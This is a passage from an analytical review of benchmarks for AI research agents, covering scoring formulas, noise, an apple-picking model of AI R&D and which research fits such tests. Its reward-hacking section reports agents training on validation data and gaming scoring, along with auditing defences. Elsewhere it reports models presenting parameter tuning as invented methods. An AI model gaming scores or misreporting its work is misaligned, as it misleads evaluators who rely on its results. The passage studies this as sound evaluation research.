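|---|---|---|
| Best human method | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

Every model gained about seven or eight points between its first test and its final submission, but none reached the human average. The gap varied by area. Opus 4.6 beat the best human methods in robotics (45.6 to 41.7) and in optimisation and theory (50.1 to 41.3). Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead in three areas, though its lead in language models was only a tenth of a point.

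These results date from May 2026, and newer models would probably do better. On TasteVal, Opus 4.6 needed about two and a half times as much compute as the experts to reach the same score, while Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much.

The agents were often better at tuning than at inventing. On four tasks, Lyu and colleagues compared their usual instructions, which ask for a new method, with instructions to optimise the existing one. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with both, but the other models did better when allowed to tune, especially after several rounds. Experts who read the submissions found that most recombined parts of the baselines and presented the result as new. DeepSeek and Qwen often searched over settings and described this as discovering a method. The scoring program can't distinguish tuning from invention if the settings are inside the editable region,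 so even on MLS-Bench a good score doesn't prove that the agent invented anything.

For example, Opus 4.6 wrote an attention kernel that the experts placed in the same class as FlashAttention-2, a well-known published method. The kernel handled the calculation correctly and included a wide range of configurations for the H100. But it used none of the special features of the H100's generation of chips, which an engineer might have tried in order to make it faster.

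Lyu and colleagues also tried removing some of their restrictions. Without the limit on model size, some agents beat the best human method by submitting a larger model, but scores did not rise consistently. When agents were allowed to edit more of the code, they often changed parts unrelated to the question, and their results got worse. Web search and extra background reading brought only modest gains, which ordinary rounds of testing and revision easily matched.

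Running the whole suite takes a lot of compute, so Lyu and colleagues also offer MLS-Bench-Lite, a 30-task subset that takes 99.2 H100-hours, about a seventh as much. Other groups already use it, and it is the main benchmark in *JANUS* (2026), which presents a system for long research projects. Public tasks can also end up in training data. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) used data from some MLS-Bench-Lite tasks to train its models for judging research ideas. The paper discloses this and keeps those tasks in its evaluation to report on the complete subset. Its scores are therefore weaker evidence of how the system would do on unfamiliar problems.

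### Whether the improvements generalise

To test generalisation, Lyu and colleagues marked one setting in each task as unlike the others. Most models' first proposals did worse in that setting, but the gap had narrowed by the final submission, especially for the stronger models. This suggests that the agents were improving the method, not just fitting it to particular data. The evidence is more limited for the tasks on training language models. For most of these tasks, the published task list gives only two groups of measurements, text prediction and multiple-choice accuracy, and both appear to come from the same trained model.

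In a harder test, Lyu and colleagues hid one of three settings from the agents' software and allowed it many more attempts. One system, OpenEvolve, keeps a population of programs and repeatedly alters the best ones. Another, TTT-Discover, trains the language model itself on the results of its experiments. With both, scores in the two visible settings held steady or rose while the score in the hidden setting fell. The test covered only a few quick tasks, and only two for TTT-Discover, but the result is what one would expect when a long search is guided by only part of what the designer cares about. A designer who allows many trials therefore needs more varied settings, or a hidden one, to tell a better method from one that only suits the visible data.

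Lyu and colleagues also let agents choose between many small experiments and a few large ones. In the standard version of five language model training tasks, an agent could train a 345-million-parameter model three times. In the new version, the agent could divide the compute for the first two runs among models of 51, 124, 199 or 345 million parameters, with up to 20 tests. With the same number of tokens per run, that compute would be enough for 13 runs of the smallest model.

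Most agents did worse with this freedom. Opus 4.6 spent heavily and its score fell, while GPT-5.4 spent little and was the only model to improve. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the agents lack the judgment to choose informative experiments. That is plausible, but there were only five tasks, and the small models may be part of the problem. If a change helps at 51 million parameters and hurts at 345 million, even a careful researcher could draw the wrong conclusion from the smaller runs.

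## Scoring functions, starting solutions and room to improve

An agent's normalised score on a task is its improvement over the starting solution divided by the improvement that the reference solution or expert baseline achieves. The score therefore depends partly on how weak the task's author makes the starting solution and which strong solution the author chooses for comparison.

### How the anchors change a score

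In one AutoLab task, the agent has 12 hours to train a language model from scratch on about 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The raw score is perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. Xu and colleagues give two pairs of anchors for this task. Their description puts the starting solution at about 95 and the reference at about 23, but their table of scoring anchors lists 25 and 18. Combining these numbers shows how much each anchor matters:

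| Starting solution | Reference solution | Score for a perplexity of 22 | Score for a perplexity of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 95 | 18 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 23 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 95 | 23 | 1.01 | 1.04 |

A model with a perplexity of 22 is less than halfway from the starting solution to the reference if their perplexities are 25 and 18, but it beats the reference if they are 95 and 23. A weak starting solution also brings the scores of good submissions closer together. Cutting perplexity from 22 to 20 adds 0.29 to the score if the starting solution is at 25 and the reference at 18, but less than 0.03 if the starting solution is at 95.

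The formula works badly for speed, where a good solution may be a hundred times faster than the starting code. In another AutoLab task, the agent has to speed up an attention routine that takes 750 milliseconds, and the reference takes 100. Claude Opus 4.6 got it down to 18. The ordinary formula gives this 1.13, and gives a 50-millisecond version 1.08, although Opus's version is nearly three times as fast. For speed tasks, Xu and colleagues therefore use logarithms:

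score = ½ × log(starting time / agent's time) / log(starting time / reference time)

The reference now scores 0.5, the 50-millisecond version 0.67 and Opus's version 0.93.

AutoLab caps all scores at 1. On the logarithmic scale, an agent reaches the cap when its speed-up is the square of the reference's. In a text-matching task, the reference is about 4 times as fast as the starting code, so a 16-fold speed-up earns full marks, and Opus 4.6 averaged 1.00. In a signal-processing task, the reference is 10,000 times as fast, so full marks would require a speed-up of 100 million. The agent's code would have to transform 32,768 numbers in 100 nanoseconds, which is not physically realistic on the suite's hardware. The best score on this task was 0.60, which may be close to the highest achievable.

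A suite's overall score also depends on how it combines its tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn average a model's runs on each TasteVal task, counting any run worse than the starting solution as 0, and then take the geometric mean over the tasks. If no run on a task beats the starting solution, that task counts as 0.01. A model that matched the experts on seven tasks but never beat the starting solution on the eighth would score 0.56, compared with 0.88 under an ordinary average. The geometric mean stops a huge score on one easy task from hiding a failure elsewhere, but it makes the result sensitive to the choice of 0.01.

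### Fast scores and lucky scores

A scoring function has to guide the agent as well as grade it. A continuous scale does this better than a pass mark because it shows whether each change helped. With a pass mark, an agent halfway to it would get the same result as one that had achieved nothing.

The agent also needs its score quickly, because scoring uses up GPU budget like any other work. Scoring a TasteVal submission usually takes less than 10 minutes for the validation and test sets together. Opus 5.5 runs about 24 experiments per attempt, so scoring would take at most about four of the 40 hours, compared with about 24 if each submission took an hour to score.

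Scores vary by chance, even when the agent repeats the same experiment. Training starts from random numbers, some GPU operations give slightly different results each time, and a programmer can implement the same description in more than one way. To estimate this noise, Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments, taken from four of their tasks, nine times each with new random seeds. The scores varied by about a fifth of the average change between one submission and the next. The true figure is probably higher, because they did not have the Coder write the programs again.

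Noise matters more when the anchors are close together. In an AutoLab task on choosing training data, the starting solution scores 38 per cent for following instructions correctly and the reference scores 48 per cent, so a chance gain of two percentage points adds 0.2 to the normalised score. In a task on visual mathematics, where the anchors are 20 and 65 per cent, the same gain adds only 0.04.

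Choosing the best of many noisy scores then makes an agent appear to improve even when its solutions don't. For example, suppose an agent makes 24 submissions that all have a true score of 0.70, and chance moves each validation score by a standard deviation of 0.05. The best score so far will average 0.74 after three submissions, 0.78 after ten and 0.80 after all 24. A chart of these best scores would show improvement with most of the gains early on, as in real research.

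A hidden test set exposes only some of the luck in a winning score. If the winning submission happened to suit the validation documents, its test score will fall back towards 0.70. If it won because of a lucky random seed, the trained model is slightly better and will probably do better on the test set too, but the agent's method is no better and would lose the advantage with another seed. Only repeated runs can show this, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a TasteVal experiment with a different seed.

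Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the validation and test scores of the submissions that models marked as official. The gap was smallest for the weakest and strongest models and much larger for those in between. The test score that models lost by not picking their best submission followed the same pattern. Weak models may not optimise enough to fit the validation set's quirks, while strong ones may optimise more carefully.

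Evaluators can make the same mistake as the agent if they report only the best attempt. Xu and colleagues gave each model three attempts at every AutoLab task. On average, Opus 4.6's best attempt scored 0.08 above its mean, while the less consistent Kimi K2.6's best scored 0.14 above its mean. On the data-selection task, DeepSeek V4 Pro had a higher best score than Opus (0.95 to 0.86) but a lower average (0.46 to 0.64). For the least consistent models, the three scores on a task typically spanned about a third of the scale, so a ranking based on single attempts would be unreliable.

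Some developers of research agents, such as Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, define an agent's result as the best reward from any of its attempts, although they note that repeating a plan may give a different outcome. Scoring by the best attempt favours agents that make more attempts. Their own system made half as many attempts as its rival and still got a 10 per cent higher reward, so this bias can't explain its lead.

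### Picking apples

The starting solution also affects which kind of ability a task measures. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot is cheap and fast but can reach only the lower branches, while a person can reach the whole tree. In their model, the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

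remaining improvements = λe<sup>−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>A</sub></sup> + (1 − λ)e<sup>−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub></sup>

Here λ is the share of all improvements that the agent can find, which the robot's height represents. The amounts spent on human and agent work are *x*<sub>H</sub> and *x*<sub>A</sub>, and *r*<sub>H</sub> and *r*<sub>A</sub> are the rates at which people and agents find the improvements within their reach. The term that begins with λ covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick. The other term covers the high apples, which only people can pick, so it doesn't include *x*<sub>A</sub>.

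Suppose that the agent can find 60 per cent of the improvements (λ = 0.6) and that it works ten times as fast as a person for the same money, with *r*<sub>A</sub> = 1 and *r*<sub>H</sub> = 0.1 per $1,000. Starting from unoptimised code, each of them working alone would leave:

| Amount spent | Left by the agent | Left by the person |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 62% | 90% |
| $3,000 | 43% | 74% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 61% |
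| $10,000 | 40% | 37% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 14% |

The agent's early lead and later stall follow from its rate of progress, which is the derivative of the formula with respect to *x*<sub>A</sub>, with the sign reversed:

λ*r*<sub>A</sub>e<sup>−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>A</sub></sup>

At the start this is 0.6, so the agent finds improvements at a rate of 60 percentage points per $1,000. The rate halves about every $700 because the agent has fewer low apples left to find, and after $5,000 it is 0.4 points per $1,000. A person's rate is *r*<sub>H</sub> times everything that remains, which is 10 points per $1,000 at the start and still 6 after $5,000. The person's total improvement overtakes the agent's at about $9,200, which is called the expenditure horizon.

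Someone with a fixed budget should spend it on the agent until the two rates are equal, and after that on people. Setting the rates equal gives

*x*<sub>A</sub> = (1 / *r*<sub>A</sub>) × ln[λ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>H</sub>) / ((1 − λ)*r*<sub>H</sub>)]

which is about $2,600 in the example.

In the model, a normalised score also depends on how much work went into the reference. If the author spent $5,000 of effort on it, the reference includes 39 per cent of the possible improvements, and an agent that finds 60 per cent scores 1.5. If the author spent $20,000, the reference includes 86 per cent and the same agent scores 0.69. A score above 1 on code that nobody has optimised therefore doesn't show that the agent can find the difficult improvements.

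If people have already spent $20,000 on the code before the agent starts, only 14 per cent of the improvements remain, and the agent can find 8 of those 14 points. That is much less than it would have found in untouched code, but the final result is much better, with 5 per cent of the improvements left rather than 40. If another agent of the same kind has already made the improvements it can find, a new one finds almost nothing. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that one agent may be worth a week of human work, but two are not worth two weeks.

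Cunningham and Shetty point out several simplifications in the model. Search is undirected, so earlier discoveries don't help anyone decide where to look next. In reality, people do direct their attention, and they aren't sure how much this would change the results. The model also ignores the supply of GPUs for experiments, and treats people and agents as separate workers although people use AI to work faster. No discovery opens up new ones, whereas a new human idea often creates easy follow-up work for agents. The sharp limit at λ is also a simplification, since an agent may occasionally find a difficult improvement.

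On AlgoTune, a benchmark for speeding up numerical programs, an agent achieved one of the largest gains, a 142-fold speedup, by replacing plain Python with calls to a fast standard library. In Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent tried about 700 changes over two days and kept about 20, which together shortened training by about 11 per cent. Most were small adjustments, and some only changed the random seed. On the NanoGPT speedrun, Cunningham and Shetty credit AI systems with gains of about 1 per cent each, compared with 21 per cent for the human-invented Muon optimiser.

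But agents sometimes find improvements in code that experts have worked on for a long time. TTT-Discover, for example, produced a GPU kernel used in protein prediction that was over 15 per cent faster than the best human version. The experts who had set the problem thought it used a similar strategy to the best human solutions but executed it better. Even code that experts have worked on heavily may still have easy improvements that people overlooked or found too tedious to make. Cunningham and Shetty estimate the value of the agents of March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, and they describe the evidence as loose. The agents available now can probably find harder improvements.

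### AutoLab

AutoLab's tasks start from code that works but is deliberately weak, so nearly all the possible improvements are still to be made. For most of the tasks on ordinary programs, the reference solution is at least ten times as fast as the starting code. In one task, which matches the rows of two database tables, the reference solution cuts the running time from 20 seconds to 0.04.

The suite has 15 tasks of this kind, such as sorting 50 million numbers or building a search engine, and four on GPU kernels. Another ten are puzzles, each built around one key insight. In one, the agent must design a network that sorts 16 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, starting from 80. The remaining seven involve developing AI models, for example by choosing 5,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000. Two experts besides the author reviewed each task. They checked, among other things,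 that the reference solution scored about the same each time it ran.

Xu and colleagues tested 17 models and compared 11 of them in detail. Matching the reference earns 0.5 on a speed task and 1 on most others, so the models' average scores are not percentages of human performance. A solver that exactly matched every reference would average about 0.7, going by the published anchors.

| Tasks | Number | Score for matching the references | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
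|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| GPU kernels | 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Puzzles | 10 | About 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Model development | 7 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| All | 36 | About 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Opus 4.6 thus did about as well overall as the human solutions. It beat them on ordinary programs, matched them on puzzles and fell short on GPU kernels and model development. This roughly fits Cunningham and Shetty's suggestion that agents do best where they can test ideas quickly, and that improvements to pretraining are harder to reach because each experiment takes so long. An agent can time a sorting program in seconds, while a training run may use up an hour of its allotted time.

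However, some agents stalled while there were still improvements to find. On the attention task, Opus 4.6 measured and revised its code 44 times in about 40 minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 levelled off at 50 to 80 milliseconds. Grok 4.20 ran the test script once and stopped. Across the suite, Gemini's typical attempt had 12 steps and Opus's had 57, and Xu and colleagues found that persistence predicted the final score better than the quality of the first solution did. Some models took too long instead. DeepSeek V4 Pro often reasoned for so long that it ran out of time. About a quarter of all attempts by the 11 models scored 0, either because the agent submitted nothing in time or because its submission was wrong, broke a rule or did not improve on the starting code.

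The software around the model can also change how far an agent gets. On 25 of the tasks, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 with one agent program and 0.64 with another, which instructed the model to keep optimising and not to submit its first working version. In the apple-picking model, λ is a property of the whole agent, including its instructions, so a score from one setup may be a poor guide to what the model could do in a better one.

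Later systems build on this by managing the search themselves. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps a map of research ideas and decides which to test next. On ten AutoLab tasks, it averaged 67.0 per cent on the five involving ordinary programs, 1.6 points ahead of its strongest rival, and 55.8 per cent on the model-development and GPU tasks, 4.9 points ahead. With three runs per task, the 1.6-point lead could easily be chance, given how much agents' scores varied in the original tests.

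### Room above the experts

A task stops being useful when strong systems all score close to the maximum, a problem called saturation. Part of AutoLab was close to saturation from the beginning. Opus 4.6 averaged 1.00, the maximum score, on four of the 36 tasks, including the sorting network, where the reference solution of 60 comparisons is the best known. On most tasks without the logarithmic scale, matching the reference earns the maximum, so an agent gets no credit for beating it, even if there is plenty left to improve.

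Even without the cap, a task must have improvements left to find. Jaffe and Sherburn accept a task only if the best achievable score is far beyond what an expert reaches. For most of their tasks, they attribute the limit on the score to the data. No model can predict every word of a text, because the writer could have continued in several ways. The loss that even the best possible model would have is called the irreducible loss.

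An agent may hit a limit much sooner. In Jaffe and Sherburn's published data-selection example, no choice of documents would bring a model that small near the irreducible loss of web text in nine languages. The useful limit is how well this model could do with the best possible selection, which nobody knows. A designer can only estimate the remaining room for improvement by checking whether scores keep rising with more effort or better agents.

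It is possible to score above TasteVal's experts, but so far the models haven't done so by much. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.0 and Fable 5.1 have average normalised scores between 1.09 and 1.14, and their uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. This might mean that further gains are getting harder to find, as in the apple-picking model, or that each further reduction in loss matters more than its size suggests. Either way, final scores alone can't rank these four models. The time each took to reach the experts' level separates them somewhat better, though those ranges overlap too.

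Designers can also keep a task useful for longer by choosing a stronger starting solution. This spreads out the scores of good agents, as in the perplexity example, but weaker agents may then all score 0, making it impossible to use the suite to track progress from older models. TasteVal has to cover models from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, so it needs a starting solution that a weak model can beat, with enough room for a strong model to improve further.

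### Reward hacking

Whether a score can rise without better research matters more when agents optimise it harder. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) releases 169 records of agents at work on 13 research tasks. In an extreme case, the reward during the attempt on four of these tasks depended only on changes to the task's files, while separate programs measured the research result. An agent could in principle earn that reward without improving anything. The seven tasks taken from AutoLab are safer because the scoring program tests the trained model or edited code directly instead of relying on the agent's report.

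AutoLab has several other defences. The agent can run a test script but never sees the inputs for the final score, and it scores 0 if it alters a protected file. Its submission must also pass a correctness check before the score counts. In the visual mathematics task, for instance, the agent scores 0 if the model's ability to answer general questions about images falls by more than 10 per cent. During development, Xu and colleagues had another agent look for ways to cheat on each task, and repaired or removed any task on which it succeeded. They kept reading the agents' logs during the tests and fixed the new loopholes they found.

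A hidden test set doesn't stop every kind of cheating. On TasteVal, the most common violation was training on the validation set, which accounted for a third of the invalid submissions. The validation and test sets come from the same source, so this gives the agent more relevant training data and may raise its scores on both. The scores wouldn't look suspicious, so someone has to read how the agent built its submission to find the violation.

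Jaffe and Sherburn therefore audited every run. An AI auditor based on Opus 5.5 read the task, the transcripts and the logs, and had up to 100 turns to classify each submission in the run. The researchers then checked each flagged submission by hand and discarded the confirmed cases. If the official submission was discarded, they used the valid submission with the best validation score, or the starting solution's score if no valid submission was left.

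The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest setting. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, at 10 per cent of runs, and o3 and GPT-5.4 each had a rate of 8 per cent. Jaffe and Sherburn credit the low rates partly to careful instructions and a restricted environment. Checking flags by hand removes false alarms but doesn't reveal violations the auditor missed, so the true rates may be higher, especially for models skilled enough to hide them.

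Strict rules can also lower an honest agent's score. In about half of 16 Fable 5.1 runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the model wrote about a possible grader and usually settled on the stricter reading of the rules. In one run, it considered a method that offered a modest gain but that a grader might count as tuning on the validation set. It concluded that disqualification would be worse than losing the gain. Clearer rules would help, but a task author can't foresee every method an agent might try.

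Auditing is useful during an attempt as well as after it, because one false result can misdirect every later experiment. Choi and colleagues have an auditor check each result before their system learns from it. If the auditor finds that a program exploited the scoring function, the system discards the score and any lessons from it, but the experiment still counts against the budget. The auditor also checks whether the program implements the idea it was meant to test. If it doesn't, the system keeps the score and rewrites the description of the idea to match the program.

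## Which research problems fit and which do not

A research problem suits this kind of test if an agent can try several ideas on its hardware and a program can score each one quickly. Much of the work at a frontier company doesn't meet these conditions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Expert-written tasks cover design and analysis fairly well. But they usually fix the question in advance, and running an experiment on one GPU is much easier than running one on thousands.

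| Research work | Fit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | Good | A program can check and time a kernel in seconds on one GPU |
| Short training recipes | Good | A whole training run takes minutes |
| Data selection | Good | A small model trained on the chosen data gives a quick score |
| Fine-tuning | Good | Someone else has already paid for the pretraining |
| Agent scaffolding | Good | The model stays fixed, so nobody has to train anything |
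| Pretraining methods | Through a small model | The best method may change with scale |
| Scaling-law prediction | Through a small target run | Checking a forecast for a frontier run would cost too much |
| Reinforcement learning | Through a small model and short problems | Long problems take too much time and give a weak model little to learn from |
| Faults across thousands of GPUs | Poor | The faults don't occur on one GPU |
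| Months-long training runs | Poor | No short attempt can include one |
| Work inside a large private codebase | Poor | The company won't release the code |
| Coordination between teams | Poor | The agent has no colleagues |
| Choosing what to work on | Poor | Nobody learns what the rejected projects would have achieved |

### Work that fits well

Optimizing GPU kernels is the clearest example of a problem that fits. Each GPU in a large cluster runs its own copy of a kernel, so a kernel that an agent speeds up on one H100 will usually run faster on thousands of them too. If the new kernel computes the same result as the old one, researchers don't have to train a model to check whether the change did any harm.

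Fine-tuning fits because it starts from a model that has already gone through pretraining, the long first stage of learning from raw text. Agent scaffolding, the software around a model, also fits because it requires no training. Companies need this kind of work too. METR expects some frontier research to take few resources to verify, such as efficiency improvements in post-training (the training that follows pretraining), inference (running the finished model) and elicitation (getting the best performance out of it).

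Short training recipes and data selection are easy to score, but the results may not apply elsewhere. Frontier models train on ever more text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers may have to accept lower-quality documents to get enough of it. A strict filter that works well for 500 million tokens could leave a large model short of text.

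TasteVal's eight tasks come from several of these areas. They use text and images, and their topics include selecting pretraining data, training and fine-tuning language models, predicting human preferences, and making models resist adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make a model misbehave.

Important discoveries can come from experiments on this scale. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind the original papers. Some of them would have fitted into TasteVal's 40 H100-hours, or about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations:

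| Innovation | Operations in the original experiments | Number of TasteVal budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (a way of splitting text into tokens) | 9.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.15 |
| AdamW (the standard optimiser) | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.3 |
| Transformer (the architecture of most language models) | 4.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.7 |
| RMSNorm (a way of keeping values inside a model in range) | 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.3 |
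| FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) | 6.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 10 |
| ZeRO (a way of sharing training memory among GPUs) | Negligible | Close to 0 |

ZeRO also does not fit, but because it needs a lot of hardware, equivalent to about 50 H100s, even though it needs almost no computation. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible computation. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100s. His figures leave out failed and preliminary experiments, so even the Transformer might not have fitted into a single TasteVal attempt.

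### Work that fits only through a proxy

A frontier company wants pretraining methods that work in large models, but METR notes that the company may have to spend millions of dollars on training to find out whether a method works at that scale. A task can test the method only on a small model and use the result to predict whether it will work in a large one.

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In RE-Bench's scaling-law task, the agent must make a forecast about a run fifty times larger than any it may try. A company may have to extrapolate much further, and small experiments have misled researchers before. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers increase training data more slowly than model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, a rule now known as Chinchilla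 scaling. Gundlach and colleagues report that later studies traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models and to leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count. Embeddings make up more than half of the model in TasteVal's published example but a much smaller share of a large model. An agent that fitted a scaling law to models as small as the one in that example could easily repeat the mistake.

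In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A small model can learn this way on one GPU from short maths questions. It would learn much less from a programming job that takes hours, because each attempt is slow and a weak model almost never succeeds. A training method that works on short questions may therefore fail on long jobs. There is also less evidence on how such findings carry over. Barnett counts only pretraining innovations, and Gundlach and colleagues leave reinforcement learning out of their study, though they think it may have scale effects of its own.

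### Work that hardly fits

Some problems don't arise on one GPU. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, describes three problems with using the Muon optimiser at scale. The developers had to update matrices split across GPUs without repeating work, monitor attention scores with little overhead, and fit the optimiser's data into memory. With a small model on one GPU, the matrices stay whole and memory is rarely a problem.

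Large runs also need supervision while under way, which Chan and colleagues describe as tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and quick interventions. A task writer could give an agent the logs of a failed run and ask for the cause. This would test diagnosis, but not the decision about whether to stop an expensive run before anyone knows what is wrong.

The run itself is far too long for a task. According to the Kimi Team (2025) in *Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI's model of that name has 32 billion active parameters (the ones that work on any given token) and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes

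6 × (3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.55 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations,

or about 240 years on one H100. An agent with 40 hours never has to decide whether a small rise in loss in the sixth week is noise or the start of a failure.

A company's codebase contains years of decisions that nobody wrote down. A public repository is a partial substitute, since even short programs can contain old, unnoticed bugs. In the NanoGPT speedrun, compiled code silently ignored a setting for months until an AI system noticed. A company could build tasks from its own code, but outsiders couldn't check the results.

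TasteVal's tasks also require no real-time coordination with other agents, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. A designer could have language models play those agents, but the score would then depend partly on how the models behaved.

Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part of research to score. Jaffe and Sherburn consider it part of research taste but don't measure it. One substitute is to show a model two ideas whose results are already known and ask which did better. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems sometimes beat human experts at this. But picking the better of two ideas for a benchmark is much easier than deciding whether the benchmark is worth improving.

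### METR's criteria

In July 2026, METR needed an optimisation problem to compare what people and agents achieve for the same money. It listed eight criteria for a good one and chose the NanoGPT speedrun, which it believes meets most of them.

| Criterion | The NanoGPT speedrun |
|---|---|
| The problem resembles frontier AI research | It involves pretraining a language model, but at a far smaller scale |
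| The outcome is well defined | Time to reach a fixed loss |
| Progress is regular | Many small gains over the past year |
| Data exist on the returns to human effort | Very roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain |
| Progress is cheap to verify | A run takes under two minutes, but noise makes many repeats necessary |
| Agents have not already optimised the starting point much | A few earlier records came partly from agents |
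| The agent doesn't know of later solutions | True only for recent starting points |
| The agent has not trained on the problem | Unknown, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed it |

METR considers resemblance to frontier research the most important criterion. It warns that the other criteria, which all narrow the choice of problems to make measurement practical, could make agents look more useful than they are.

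Scoring a task on a single well-defined outcome gives little credit to changes that help in other ways. For example, Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm brings only a modest gain in efficiency but makes training more stable and reliable. Requiring regular progress rules out problems that depend on rare breakthroughs, even though Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the efficiency gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale, to one change of architecture. Requiring results that can be checked with little time and compute favours an agent that tries hundreds of small changes over a researcher who spends weeks planning one large experiment.

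But the last two criteria don't favor agents. They guard against overstating the ability of a model that trained on the speedrun or remembers later records. They can conflict with the requirement that the starting point contain no work by agents. An old record meets that requirement, but the model may know the records that followed. Starting from a recent record avoids this problem, but that record may already include the improvements an agent would find most easily.

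### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun began in May 2024. Its main track starts from the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The target is a loss of 3.28 on web text. Contributors may change the architecture, the optimiser, the settings and the low-level code. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

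A researcher at METR, with help from Claude Code, used the code and description that come with each record to classify all 77 by how non-obvious the idea was. Shallow changes include upgrading a library or adjusting a setting. Moderate changes adapt a known technique in a way that takes expertise, such as raising the batch size in three stages. Deep changes introduce a new idea or borrow an unexpected one from another area. Muon, the third record, counts as a breakthrough because other developers adopted it widely.

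Shallow and moderate changes account for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speed-up. Successive speed-ups multiply, so deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. The labels depend on one researcher's judgement, with help from an AI system, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse this result.

The contest depended on research, but much of it had been done elsewhere. Record 12, for example, achieved a 30 per cent speed-up by adopting FlexAttention, a sophisticated existing library. By METR's count, ideas imported from papers and libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Once contributors had used up the known techniques, they had to find new ones, and from record 19 onwards no single change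 gained more than 8 per cent.

Even inventing a new method can take only a few days. The two contributors METR interviewed estimated that six of the later records took them 5 to 40 hours each, or 142 hours in total, for a combined gain of 9.8 per cent. One record introduced a new attention mechanism, which took about 28 hours and cut training time by 3.1 per cent. The contributor had tried about 30 ideas, most of which failed. The median expert spent longer than 28 hours on a TasteVal task, though that estimate leaves out the contributor's months of background reading and discussion.

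In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) turned the speedrun into a scored environment for AI systems. They argue that discoveries from it often help language modelling in general. To prevent cheating, the environment replaces the program's loss function with its own, but they acknowledge that this also rules out real improvements to the loss function. METR is more cautious about how well discoveries generalise, because training a model with 124 million parameters probably differs a lot from training one with more than 100 billion.

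### Muon at larger scales

Muon is the best evidence that a discovery from the speedrun can matter to frontier companies. For each weight matrix in a model's hidden layers, it averages the recent gradients and adjusts the result so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, were trained with Muon, and *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 was too. Kimi K2 has a trillion total parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's model.

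Developers had to modify Muon for large-scale training. *MeqMuon* credits Liu and colleagues with adding weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and rescaling updates to about the same size as AdamW's. Moonshot AI then found, according to its *Kimi K2* announcement, that attention scores grew out of control during scaling, more often with Muon than with AdamW, and that existing remedies weren't good enough. The company added a limit on these scores, called the new optimiser MuonClip, and used it to pretrain Kimi K2 without a sudden jump in loss. Someone training a small model for a few minutes would have had little reason to look for this fix.

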